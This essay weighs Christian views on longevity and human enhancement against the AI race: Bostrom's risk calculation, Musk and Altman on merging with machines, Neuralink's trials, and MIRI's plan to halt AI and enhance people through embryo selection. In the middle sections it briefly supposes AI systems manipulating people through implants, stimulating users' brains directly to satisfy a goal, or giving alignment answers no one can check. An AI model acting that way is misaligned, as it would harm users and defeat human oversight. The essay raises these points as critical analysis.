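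Paul calls death the last enemy, and the Wisdom of Solomon says that God did not make it. In Comment's *Don't Die?* (2026), Mark Roosien describes how Nikolai Fyodorov, a devout Moscow librarian who died in 1903, took this to mean that humanity had a "common task" of defeating disease, ageing and death and then using technology to resurrect all its ancestors. His ideas gave rise to Russian cosmism. He drew them from his Orthodox faith, so not everyone who sets out to abolish death has forgotten Christianity.

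Roosien wants Christians to find a response other than entrenched opposition or uncritical acceptance. He observes that Fyodorov and today's transhumanists both define immortality as biological life that never ends. A Christian can therefore agree with Fyodorov that death is an enemy and still think he misunderstood what victory over it would be. Ambrose can be read similarly. He thought death was foreign to God's original purpose but also a mercy in a damaged world. On this reading, fighting the damage does not insult God, but removing death without repairing the damage might be a mistake.

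The Bible gives no clear age limit. Christianity Today's *Can Anti-Aging Treatments Offer Abundant Life?* notes that Methuselah lived 969 years and that in Genesis 6 the human lifespan is shortened to 120 years because of human wickedness. Some readers take the 120 years as the time left before the flood, and Abraham later lives to 175. Psalm 90 puts a human life at 70 or 80 years. The Christian transhumanist Micah Redding argues that if violence cost people their long lives, recovering those years could be part of Christ's redemption. But God bars Adam and Eve from the tree of life so that they will not live for ever. This supports Benedict's view of endless life but is not an argument against reaching 120.

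### A hundred and twenty years, or for ever?

Benedict's argument about monotony and eternity is about endless life, though his argument about youth also applies to lives of several hundred years. Neither gives much reason to refuse a treatment that would let a healthy person live to 120, an age at least one person, Jeanne Calment of France, has passed.

In the article quoted in First Things' *Transhuman Transcendence*, Meilaender says that scientists who try to raise the maximum human lifespan, and not only the average, are aiming at something new. By that test, making 120 a common age would hardly be new, because it would greatly raise the average but barely change the maximum, whereas a life of 1,400 years would be new by any standard.

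Others doubt that seeking a longer life can be kept distinct from seeking immortality. The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, argues in its discussion of a report by the President's Council on Bioethics that the pursuit of even a doubled lifespan is indistinguishable in principle from the pursuit of immortality. The argument has some force, because whatever makes a healthy person of 80 want another year will probably still apply at 120, and again at 500. But a series of reasonable wishes for one more year doesn't amount to a wish never to die. The same reasons for wanting another year applied at 50 when most people died much younger than they do now, and few Christians think their grandparents should have refused antibiotics.

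Leo XIV's defence of human limits in *Magnifica Humanitas* raises the same difficulty. People can agree with him that a good life includes accepting limits and still disagree about where the limit on lifespan lies, since medicine has already moved it and the Church has welcomed the result. Accepting mortality doesn't settle how long a life should be, because someone who lived Bostrom's 1,400 years would still be mortal.

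The length of the extended life also affects whether the AI gamble is worth taking. If a successful superintelligence gave the average person 90 more years instead of 1,400, so that a typical 30-year-old died at about 120, the highest risk worth taking in the simple calculation would fall from 97 per cent to 56. In the worked example, the wait would lengthen from nine years to almost fifteen, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to about 11. There is still a case for haste if people would live only to 120, but much of that case depends on the additional centuries, which religious critics find least attractive.

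### What Americans said in 2013

Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) asked 2,012 American adults about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-six per cent said they would not want the treatments and 38 per cent said they would, but 68 per cent thought most other people would. The median ideal lifespan was 90.

| Group | Good for society (%) | Would want it personally (%) |
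|---|---|---|
| All adults | 41 | 38 |
| White evangelical Protestants | 34 | 28 |
| White mainline Protestants | 41 | 37 |
| Black Protestants | 54 | 47 |
| White Catholics | 31 | 35 |
| Hispanic Catholics | 44 | 46 |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 43 | 39 |

These figures count against the idea that religion teaches people to excuse death. People with no religious affiliation were about as reluctant as everyone else. Among people who believed in life after death, 43 per cent thought the treatments would be good for society, compared with 37 per cent of those who didn't believe in it. Attendance at worship made almost no difference to people's answers to that question. Race and ethnicity mattered more, with Black and Hispanic Americans more favourable than white Americans whatever their religion.

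White evangelicals are a partial exception. Among those who went to church every week, 22 per cent wanted the treatment for themselves, compared with 40 per cent of those who went less often. This may reflect teaching about death, or other differences between the two groups. HuffPost's *Radical Life Extension, Anti-Aging Prospects Draw Wary Response* reports that none of 18 major American religious groups had a formal position at the time, so weekly churchgoers were not following an official ruling.

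The survey is now dated, and 54 per cent of respondents had never heard of the idea before the interviewer raised it. Many may have imagined 40 extra years of frailty. Bostrom makes a similar point about the belief that a life is complete at about 70. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom wanted to keep their remaining time even in poor health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

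### Does accepting death make people more careful with AI?

People who are at peace with dying would probably be in less of a hurry to build superintelligence. This is an inference from Benedict's and Meilaender's arguments and Bostrom's model. Benedict and Meilaender don't draw it themselves, and Pew didn't ask about AI. Bostrom comes close when he grants that anyone who held the "full cup" view should want a significantly longer delay, though he then argues against that view.

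This follows from his equation. If a successful launch would leave the death rate unchanged and life no better, m₀ and m₁ are equal and the acceptable risk is zero. But someone who accepts a normal lifespan could still have a reason to gamble. If life after the launch were twice as good, the simple calculation would allow a risk of up to 50 per cent with no extra years.

People may also accept their own deaths more readily than other people's. A Christian who doesn't fear dying may still want a cure for a child with cancer as soon as possible, and Bostrom's argument for haste appeals to that wish as well as to self-interest. Confidence in the resurrection could even make someone less afraid of human extinction. The conviction that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent would restrain such a believer, and people can hold it whether or not they want to live to 1,400.

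People who want very long lives can still be patient about AI. Bostrom calculates that if ordinary medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent, it might make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years, because most people alive today could still expect to live to see it. Ageing research that doesn't depend on superintelligence would therefore reduce the pressure to launch it early. If religious critics persuaded governments to stop that research, everyone who disagreed with them about death would have a stronger reason to hurry.

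## Would merging with machines keep people safe?

Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years can't wait for ageing research to make the race less urgent, or for uploaded minds to compete in it. Elon Musk thought it would be quicker to connect living brains to AI so closely that people would share in its intelligence instead of facing it as a rival. He founded Neuralink in 2016 to build the implants, which now let some paralysed people use a computer by thought. This is an achievement, but it gives little support to the idea that merging with AI would protect anyone from it.

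### Musk's reasons and Altman's

In an interview for Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk said that humans became much cleverer than other primates and pushed them into small habitats, and that machines might do the same to us. In Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 essay, he says people will either merge with AI or be left behind, at best like house cats. He chose implants over genetics because a child takes twenty years to grow up.

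Musk's argument depends on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between a person and a machine. People send information slowly, often by typing on a phone with two thumbs. Musk thinks an AI that has to wait for them will act independently of them, and that the more it is "other", the more likely it is to turn on them. He argues that a fast enough connection would make the AI another layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system (roughly, appetite and emotion) and the cortex (planning and reasoning). The AI's solution to a problem would feel like the user's own idea. His political argument is that billions of people, each with a share of AI power, could keep one another in check.

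Sam Altman, who founded OpenAI with Musk and others, argued in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merger is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, humanity might serve only as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed).

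This argument is weaker than it looks, because members of a single species fight over dominance all the time. Merged people could fight one another, or the people who had refused to merge. Altman also allowed that merging might mean becoming close friends with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that friendship isn't a merger and takes him to mean something far more radical. His argument does require something more radical, since friendship would still leave two species.

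Altman also assumed that superhuman AI will come unless humanity destroys itself first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) observes that people who talk this way describe the future as both a contest and fate. Those who think governments can halt AI development, as MIRI does, have an alternative to merging. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* replies that enforcing such limits would take unprecedented surveillance and coercion. It suggests that people will probably gamble on AI and then need to merge with machines in some way to keep their grasp on the world.

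Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that announced its plans in January 2026 with $252 million in initial funding. OpenAI said in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it invested because brain interfaces will give people a more natural way to use AI. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that such a device matters as much as artificial general intelligence because it makes AI meaningful to people. Neither reason concerns human survival. The Nation (2026) contrasts Altman's 2017 essay with his remark in May 2026 that OpenAI wants tools to "augment and elevate people", not replace them.

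### What implants can do in 2026

The first person to receive a Neuralink implant was Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. In January 2024 a robot sewed electrode threads into his motor cortex, as Vance describes in *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine profile with the same title as Altman's essay. Arbaugh used to move a cursor with a stick held in his mouth, and now he moves it by thinking about where it should go.

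In November 2026, Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reported that Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants. American regulators had just approved a pivotal trial for people with the paralysing disease ALS. A company can use this kind of late-stage trial to support an application to sell a device, but regulators have not approved the implant itself. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies of controlling a computer or robotic arm and of turning attempted speech into words, with a study of artificial vision to follow. All of these are for people with serious disabilities, although in 2017 Musk expected healthy people to be using implants in eight to ten years.

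Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. Picking the right square out of 1,024 conveys ten bits, so a user who does it every two seconds scores five. In 2024 the company reported that Arbaugh had reached 8, against about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. The linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages all convey about 39 bits per second. Implants that decode attempted speech come closer to the speed of conversation. Two Californian teams reported 62 and 78 words a minute in 2023, compared with about 160 in normal English conversation.

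So a healthy person can still convey more to an AI by talking. Musk hopes to change this by adding electrodes. In 2024 he suggested that the rate might reach a million bits per second within five years, 125,000 times Arbaugh's score.

Merge Labs' founders plan to read the brain with ultrasound instead of electrodes, which reach only millimetres into the tissue, while ultrasound reaches centimetres. They also plan to add proteins to neurons to make the neurons' activity easier to detect. Delivering the proteins would presumably take a gene therapy, and no current one could spread widely enough through the brain. Blania expects the work to take many years. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, citing the journal Nature, gives an estimate of decades.

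Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from a company working on a similar method, says that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. Aleph has an interest in making electrodes look bad, but its figure, if anything, overstates what they capture. Even if each electrode picked up ten neurons, together they would record only 10,000 of roughly 86 billion.

Sumner Norman, another founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum". That is probably true of the hardware, but the restorative devices in these trials mostly turn a person's intentions into cursor movements or speech, or aim to provide sight. Musk's merger would also require putting an AI's reasoning into the brain in a form the user experiences as thinking, which nobody has done. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", which overstates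 what happens when software turns his motor signals into cursor movements.

### Why a faster connection may not help

Brain recording has improved far more slowly than computing. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from a thousand neurons to a million would take ten doublings, or about seventy years. Engineers may beat the trend, perhaps with AI's help, but they would have to beat it by a wide margin to finish such an interface before AI surpasses humans. Musk himself said that superintelligence shouldn't get too far ahead of the interface.

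A better device could still be limited by how fast its user thinks. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech, argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people think and act at only about ten bits per second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. (Their figure for speech is lower than Coupé's because they allow for how predictable most words are in context.) They suggested that Musk could use a telephone instead of his electrodes. If they are right, the bottleneck is mostly in the thinking, and an implant would do little to remove it.

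Suppose an AI makes a thousand decisions a second and its human partner can weigh one every ten seconds. The pair will lose to any AI that works alone if she has to approve every decision, and she will see only one in 10,000 if she just reviews what she can.

When Wait But Why raised the difference in speed, Musk agreed that more bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". By 2024 he sounded more modest still. When Fridman asked in *Transcript for Elon Musk* whether Neuralink was the best current approach to AI safety, Musk answered that it might help but was no panacea. He compared a slow-speaking human to a plant, which you might want to make happy but can't learn much from. This is his best point, since an AI that knows more about what people want can serve them better. But serving them must already be its goal, and Yudkowsky's first plan failed because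 of that difficulty. A faster connection would also give an AI without that goal more information about how to manage people, and an AI that does care about them may need only a keyboard.

Musk answers this by comparing a superintelligence to the cortex, which is much cleverer than the limbic system but spends most of its effort keeping it happy. A superintelligence might likewise serve the people attached to it, with humans as its "source of will". However, the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and die together, whereas a company trains an AI somewhere else, and connecting it to a brain by cable can't give it the same stake in that person's survival. An AI whose job was to keep the limbic system happy could also take the obvious short cut of stimulating it directly through the electrodes already in place.

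The third objection is that somebody else could use the electrodes. Wait But Why describes a hacker changing a person's vote without the person finding out. A commentary published by the World Economic Forum (2017) predicts that governments, insurers and advertisers will be just as interested, and describes a future in which the state makes implants compulsory at birth to prevent immoral behaviour. These are speculations, but Dutch doctors reported a milder effect in 2014. A man who received deep brain stimulation for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for the songs of Johnny Cash. Nobody had intended this, and he experienced the taste as his own, but it went away when the batteries ran down.

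Musk's design would make such influence harder to notice. A person who reads a chatbot's advice on a screen knows where it came from and can distrust it, but once the advice feels like her own thought, she loses the most ordinary way to check it.

### Whose act is it?

An old theological distinction applies to this problem. Thomas Aquinas held that an act is properly human only when it comes from a person's deliberate will. If a man scratches his beard while thinking about something else, the scratching isn't a human act in the full sense, and he earns no praise or blame for it. By this standard Arbaugh's chess moves are entirely his own, since he chooses each move and the implant only carries it out.

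The case changes when the machine supplies the person's choice. OpenAI expects brain interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" and work from limited and noisy signals. A woman who can't speak might be trying to answer her estranged brother when the system picks up a faint signal, predicts "I forgive you" and says it aloud in her voice. She is tired, the words are kind, and she lets them stand. Christians believe that forgiving someone matters before God, so they would care whether she has forgiven him. She could still make the words hers by agreeing to them afterwards. But if the system supplied that agreement too, it is hard to see what would be left for her to do.

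Aquinas also taught that only God can move the will directly from outside, because God made it. Everything else, such as anger or wine, works on it indirectly by changing how things look to us. An implant that stirred up appetites would also act indirectly, so on his account its user would remain free, though perhaps less responsible. His view is a reason to doubt that a device could take over the will itself, but it offers little reassurance to someone whose every perception passes through a device.

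In 1965, the Second Vatican Council called conscience a person's most secret core, where he is alone with God. Although the bishops weren't writing about brain implants, a believer could reasonably ask whether a person with an implant is still alone with God if a company can read their brain activity and send the implant a software update.

Depending on a company also carries practical risks. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* makes a secular objection to trusting Musk in particular, but a well-meaning company can also fail. In 2010, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy joined a trial of an implant that warned her of seizures. She came to feel that she and the device had become one, much as Musk hopes users will. When the manufacturer ran out of money, she and her husband offered to mortgage their house to keep the implant, but surgeons removed it, and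 she grieved for it. Frederic Gilbert, the ethicist who studied her case, asks whether removing such a device can violate a person's rights.

Musk's hope that billions of merged people would check one another's power has the same weakness. If three companies made all the implants, those companies would hold much of the power he wants to disperse.

Jacob Shatzer, a Baptist theologian, argues in *Transhumanism and the Image of God* (2019) that tools train their users in what to want. He borrows the word "liturgies" for the small daily habits involved, because they form people as worship does, and he thinks many of today's habits teach us to expect control. People who have spent years with smartphones may therefore find a brain implant attractive for reasons they never examined. Altman unintentionally gave this argument some support when he claimed that the merge had already begun. His evidence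 was that phones and social media feeds control how people feel, and he admitted to having been addicted himself.

Tools have always shaped what people want. Printed Bibles changed what Christians wanted from their clergy, and few Protestants regret it. Shatzer recommends practices that form other desires, such as shared meals and attention to a particular place, but he doesn't ask anyone to give up technology. His argument can't show that an implant would be wrong, but it weakens the reply that people will be free to choose, if the device helps form the preferences they use to judge it.

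### The cyborg as creature

Other theologians think much of this worry assumes a self-contained human being who never existed. In *Cyborg Selves* (2012, under the name Thweatt-Bates), Jeanine Thweatt takes up the cyborg that the feminist scholar Donna Haraway used in 1985 to question the firm lines between humans, animals and machines. Thweatt distinguishes this cyborg, a body joined to other things and unable to live without them, from the uploaded mind, which is supposed to escape the body. She finds the cyborg much closer to what Christians ought to believe about creatures.

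Her approach refutes the weak objection that implants are unnatural. A woman with a pacemaker depends on a machine, an engineer and an electricity supply, but before she had it she already depended on her parents and the bacteria in her gut. Arbaugh told Vance that before his implant he felt he only took resources and gave nothing back. A theologian who emphasizes dependence would welcome the implant but disagree with how he judged his earlier life.

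Thweatt wasn't writing about AI safety, and accepting the cyborg doesn't commit anyone to Musk's plan. Musk wants the merger so that people won't be at the mercy of something stronger. Someone who starts from creaturely dependence expects to be at the mercy of others anyway, and will ask whether those others can be trusted. Neuralink's critics ask the same question, so the two theological camps are closer on this proposal than their views of the cyborg suggest.

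### Pew's two surveys

Ordinary believers have been wary of brain chips. In March 2016 the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they would want an implant that made healthy people much better at concentrating and processing information. Sixty-six per cent said no and 32 per cent said yes. Most highly religious people said the implant would be meddling with nature, while most of the least religious saw it as another way people try to better themselves. Religion made more difference to these answers than to those in Pew's survey on living to 120.

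In Pew's next survey, carried out in November 2021 and published in 2022, 78 per cent did not want a chip for faster and more accurate thinking. Some 56 per cent thought widespread use would be bad for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be good. More religious people were again more likely to object. The wording had changed, so the shift since 2016 may be smaller than it looks. But 77 per cent favoured implants that would help paralysed people to move, which is close to what Neuralink has since done.

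Both surveys are dated, since Pew finished them before Arbaugh's operation and before most people had used a chatbot. Pew also presented the chip as an optional improvement. Musk thinks people who decline it will end up like house cats, and Americans who didn't want the chip in 2021 might answer differently if they believed him.

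## May people be made more intelligent in order to control AI?

Musk hopes that implants will let people keep up with AI while companies go on building it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, want the companies to stop until people have become intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem. MIRI's chief executive described their view in a January 2024 strategy statement and gave uploading as his example of enhancement. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher and persistent advocate of the idea, puts most of his hope in genetics. That exposes the plan to religious objections about embryos, parenthood and disability that are much older than the worry about AI. It also makes the plan slow, because genetically enhanced children would have to grow up before they could work on alignment.

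### Halt first, enhance afterwards

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their reasoning in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't think alignment is impossible, but they think human beings are not yet at a level where feeling sure of a solution is good evidence of having one. Alchemists felt sure too, but they could try again when they failed, whereas a mistaken theory of how to control a superintelligence might kill everyone the first time somebody relied on it. People a step or two smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves.

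Yudkowsky and Soares oppose asking an AI to solve the problem of controlling AI, because an AI clever enough to do so would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. An enhanced person, by contrast, would have the same kind of brain and basic social motives as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares still want intelligence to be raised slowly, in people who are visibly altruistic from the start and who work in a well-designed institution. They accept that a small team of geniuses in charge of superintelligence might be tempted to seize power.

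Soares also makes a political argument. Regulators who had halted AI would find it hard to tell when work could safely resume. Success at enhancing people would be easier to recognise, and failure would do far less damage.

*If Anyone Builds It* says that human enhancement is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". It calls for governments to shut down the AI companies first, with enhancement as only one of several projects to pursue during the halt.

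### The reversal test

More intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen, who posts under the name TsviBT, took up this worry in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where "HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification. One of his first arguments is the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised in 2006 to expose status quo bias, the habit of preferring things as they are merely because they are that way. If someone thinks that raising human intelligence would be bad on the whole, and that lowering it would be bad too, she must believe that the present level is about the best possible, and she needs to explain why it happens to be.

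Benson-Tilsen argues that raising human intelligence would probably reduce the risk from AI, since lowering it wouldn't and the present level is unlikely to be the best one. He adds that this isn't really a proof.

If people were somewhat less intelligent, they might never have built computers, let alone superintelligence. Lower intelligence could well have reduced this particular risk, but it would have been terribly harmful in every other way. Bostrom and Ord also allowed that people can have good reasons to keep things as they are, such as the cost and danger of the change itself. Benson-Tilsen needs a reason to think extra intelligence would help the people making AI safe more than it would help the people making it powerful.

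The best reason he gives is that good outcomes are narrow targets. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but cutting in a way that helps takes a great deal of knowledge. Developers who only want a more powerful system can also learn from each failure and try again. Safety researchers may get only one attempt, so they depend more on theory, where exceptional intelligence counts.

He also hopes that more intelligent developers would see the danger and stop. Yudkowsky's history offers evidence for and against this. He was clever enough at twenty to plan a Singularity for 2010, but took years of further thought to see what was wrong with the plan. Benson-Tilsen collects the opposing arguments in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He says he is still unsure but thinks enhancement would probably help.

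### What parents can buy

Embryo selection starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic fertilises several eggs, grows the embryos for about five days and removes a few cells from each for testing. A company reads the DNA and gives each embryo a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny statistical effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. Selection can change which child the parents have, but it does not alter any embryo's genes.

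The expected gain depends on the number of embryos and how widely their predicted IQs vary. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Carl Shulman and Bostrom assumed in 2014 that a very good predictor would show a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos. Choosing the best of ten would then gain about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). Choosing the best of a hundred would gain 18.8, so ten times as many embryos would add only about seven points.

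Real predictors are much less accurate. They also work less well within a family than in the general population because, as The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains, the genetic variance among siblings is only half as great. Gwern's *Embryo selection*, which extends Shulman and Bostrom's work, puts the upper limit for selecting the best of ten embryos at 9 IQ points, using the common variants that polygenic scores measure. Selecting with the best score available in 2016 would have gained about 3 points.

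Companies now advertise larger effects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, selecting embryos with the start-up Herasight's predictor can add six to nine IQ points. In November 2026 a rival, Nucleus Genomics, announced that its models could find a 14-point gap between a couple's embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* puts the gap at 14.3 points among ten embryos.

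| Estimate | What it measures | IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | Best of ten, very good predictor | 11.5 |
| Gwern, upper limit | Best of ten, common variants | 9 |
| Gwern, 2016 predictor | Best of ten | about 3 |
| Herasight, as Astral Codex Ten reports it | Gain from selection | 6–9 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | Difference among ten embryos | 14.3 |

The Nucleus figure probably isn't comparable with the others. If it is the gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, choosing the highest instead of a random one would gain only about half that, seven points. Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics* also notes that the company's own white paper gives a smaller real-world gain than the headline figure.

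Even seven points may be optimistic. According to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026), such scores explain about 10 per cent of variation on average across traits. By the same arithmetic, choosing among ten embryos with a score that explained 10 per cent of the variation in IQ would gain about five points. Scores derived mostly from Europeans also predict less well for everyone else. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated in December 2025 that current evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of screening embryos in this way. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported in December 2026 that such screening is still on sale.

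A small average gain could still matter if enough people had it. On a standard bell curve, about one person in 32,000 has an IQ above 160. If everyone gained seven points, about one in 5,000 would. But parents would have to conceive a whole generation by IVF to produce that change, and it wouldn't make anyone more intelligent than von Neumann.

### Stronger methods

Shulman and Bostrom expected the large gains to come from repeated selection. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from them and select again, so that several generations passed in the laboratory before anyone was born. Nobody has done this with human beings. Five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add as many as 65 IQ points, though Shulman and Bostrom expected diminishing returns to make the real figure lower.

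Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that become eggs and sperm, so that the child carries the change in every cell and can pass it on. The first gene-edited children, born in China in 2018, had edits targeting a single gene. A large gain in intelligence would take many edits, because each variant has only a small effect. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

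In *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that the main obstacle is getting an engineered cell into the right epigenetic state, not prediction or editing. Chemical marks on DNA help determine which genes are active, and a cell with the wrong marks can't develop into a healthy baby, whatever its genes are. He surveys several routes he considers plausible within two decades.

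Enhanced adults could become useful much sooner, but nobody knows how to enhance them. Gene therapy would have to edit a vast number of neurons in a living brain, getting past the skull, the immune system and the blood-brain barrier, which keeps out most drugs. An adult brain has also lost much of its early flexibility. Benson-Tilsen adds, in a 2026 *FAQ*, that geneticists can learn which genes are associated with intelligence by studying people already alive, whereas a researcher treating a volunteer would wait a year for one data point. He expects adult methods to take decades unless they receive enormous investment.

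### Old enough in 2052

A child conceived in December 2026 will be born around September 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its November 2026 timelines update that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. On that forecast, such AI will probably arrive in the year the child is born.

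In July the same group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments managed that, the child would be twelve or thirteen when the delay ended, and would have gained only the few points that selection offers today. If stronger methods took another ten years to develop, the first researchers to benefit would turn 25 in about 2062, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they might then need decades to solve the problem. The halt would therefore have to last well into the 2060s at least.

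Benson-Tilsen accepts most of this. He writes in his *FAQ* that genetic enhancement of children is "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence comes within 15 years. But he doubts that anyone should be confident it will. He thinks today's systems owe most of their abilities to human examples, and that AI's help with programming does little for the most important research. The AI Futures Project disagrees on this point, and its main evidence for an early date is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company.

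He also calculates the effect of more funding. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that dangerous AI arrives, and that enhanced people would end the danger in 50 years. If more funding cut that to 40 years, the risk of catastrophe would fall by 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about five percentage points. With a yearly chance of 10 per cent, it would fall by about one point, which is still a lot for a single research programme.

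The answer depends heavily on the yearly risk, and the calculation also assumes that the enhanced people succeed. At a yearly risk of 30 per cent, the chance of lasting 40 years is less than one in a million and the benefit disappears. Enhancement therefore needs a long halt to keep the yearly risk low, but Benson-Tilsen reasonably asks people who want only the halt what it is for. He compares a halt to bailing water out of a leaking boat, which is worthwhile if somebody is also mending the hull.

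### The embryos nobody chooses

When parents choose one embryo out of ten, they may freeze some of the other nine for later, but many will never be born. In its 2008 instruction on bioethics, *Dignitas Personae*, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith condemned testing embryos to select some and destroy others, and treated the destruction as abortion. The International Theological Commission asks who could claim the right to "say 'no' to a human life" once its story has begun, though it doesn't mention embryos there.

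The objection also comes from outside the churches. Pelliccioni (2026), in *Against Designer-ish Babies*, opposes embryo screening on behalf of Rehumanize International, a group that campaigns against abortion, capital punishment and war. She was answering an article in *The Economist* that defended screening by saying that parents just want the best for their children.

An AI safety programme would leave many embryos unused. If it produced 10,000 children, each chosen from ten embryos, up to 90,000 others would remain. Supporters can reply that IVF produces spare embryos anyway, but this applies only to couples who need IVF to conceive. Porneso points out that scoring works best for people able and willing to produce ten or more viable embryos, and a fertile couple would have no other reason to create them.

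A more ambitious reply is that saving the whole human race can justify a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the ethical problems have to be weighed against letting superintelligence kill everyone. This argument can only persuade people who think an early embryo matters, but less than a child does. Someone who thinks the embryo has no moral status hardly needs the argument, and a Catholic who thinks it has a right to life can't accept such reasoning, because her Church forbids deliberately killing the innocent for any purpose.

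Even for them, the appeal to an emergency fits badly with the timetable, because a world that can halt AI for 40 years is not in imminent danger and has time to look for other solutions. Benson-Tilsen would answer that every halt eventually fails and that nobody has found a better solution. That is a reason to start research early, but a weaker excuse for doing something one would otherwise think wrong.

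If scientists could select or edit eggs and sperm before fertilisation, parents could use the technique without any embryos being rejected, although developing it would almost certainly involve experiments on embryos.

### Begotten or made?

Oliver O'Donovan, an Anglican moral theologian, raised an objection that would stand even if no embryo died. He took the title of *Begotten or Made?* (1984) from the Nicene Creed, in which Christians say that the Son of God is "begotten, not made", meaning that he shares the Father's nature, unlike the creatures God made. Applying this contrast to human parents, O'Donovan argued that the children they beget are like them and therefore their equals, whereas people stand above what they make, because it is the product of their will, and can judge it by how well it turned out. He feared that people who learned to think of children as made would find it harder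 to treat them as equals.

O'Donovan wrote in the early years of IVF, long before anyone sold polygenic scores, and his book isn't about AI. But enhancement as a safety strategy is an unusually clear example of what worried him, because other people decide the child's purpose before she exists. A couple who hope for a clever daughter may want this for her sake, but people running a programme to produce alignment researchers would want her for a job. The International Theological Commission repeats an older teaching that nobody may be subordinated "as a mere means or instrument to either the species or society", and such a programme would be using her for the sake of the species.

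In the discussion of *New cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Benson-Tilsen acknowledges the danger and calls for a "motivational firewall" between his own reasons for promoting the technology and parents' reasons for using it. Parents would choose freely for their children's benefit, and nobody would press them to have geniuses for humanity's sake. This rules out the worst version of the plan but makes the plan less dependable, since children raised for their own good may choose careers unrelated to AI.

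Parents already shape their children by choosing schools and insisting on violin practice, and few people accuse them of manufacturing anyone. A follower of O'Donovan can answer that a teacher works with a child who already exists and can refuse to practise, while a genetic engineer makes the decision before there is anyone to refuse. This answer is reasonable for editing, but it doesn't work against selection, because the chosen child can't complain that her parents altered her and wouldn't exist if they had chosen differently. The remaining worry is about the parents, who accepted her because she ranked highest.

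*Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel 2026) argues that screening companies put parents under pressure to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Where only rank matters, this competition is futile, because nobody's rank changes if every child gains seven points. Those gains could still help people solve a hard problem such as controlling AI, so this criticism doesn't refute the safety case. However, the parents paying for the tests will mostly want to give their own children an advantage.

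### Genetic change without a disease

In *Dignitas Personae*, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith also rules on genetic enhancement. It accepts gene therapy in principle when doctors alter a patient's body cells to treat a disease. It rejects germline changes in the present state of research because they might harm the patient's descendants.

Besides safety concerns, the Congregation objected that genetic engineering for non-medical purposes would encourage a eugenic mentality and stigmatise people who lacked the qualities a particular culture admired. It also argued that such engineering would let some people's wishes prevail over other people's freedom. The Congregation saw the attempt to create a new type of human being as man trying to take the place of his Creator.

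That last charge fits More's hope of carrying intelligent life beyond the human form better than it fits MIRI's plan. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers somewhat cleverer than Einstein, who was not a new type of human being. The arguments about stigma and freedom don't depend on how grand the ambition is, and they have some basis in the eugenic views of some early transhumanists. Unequal access has already begun. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are buying a potential genetic advantage that others can't afford.

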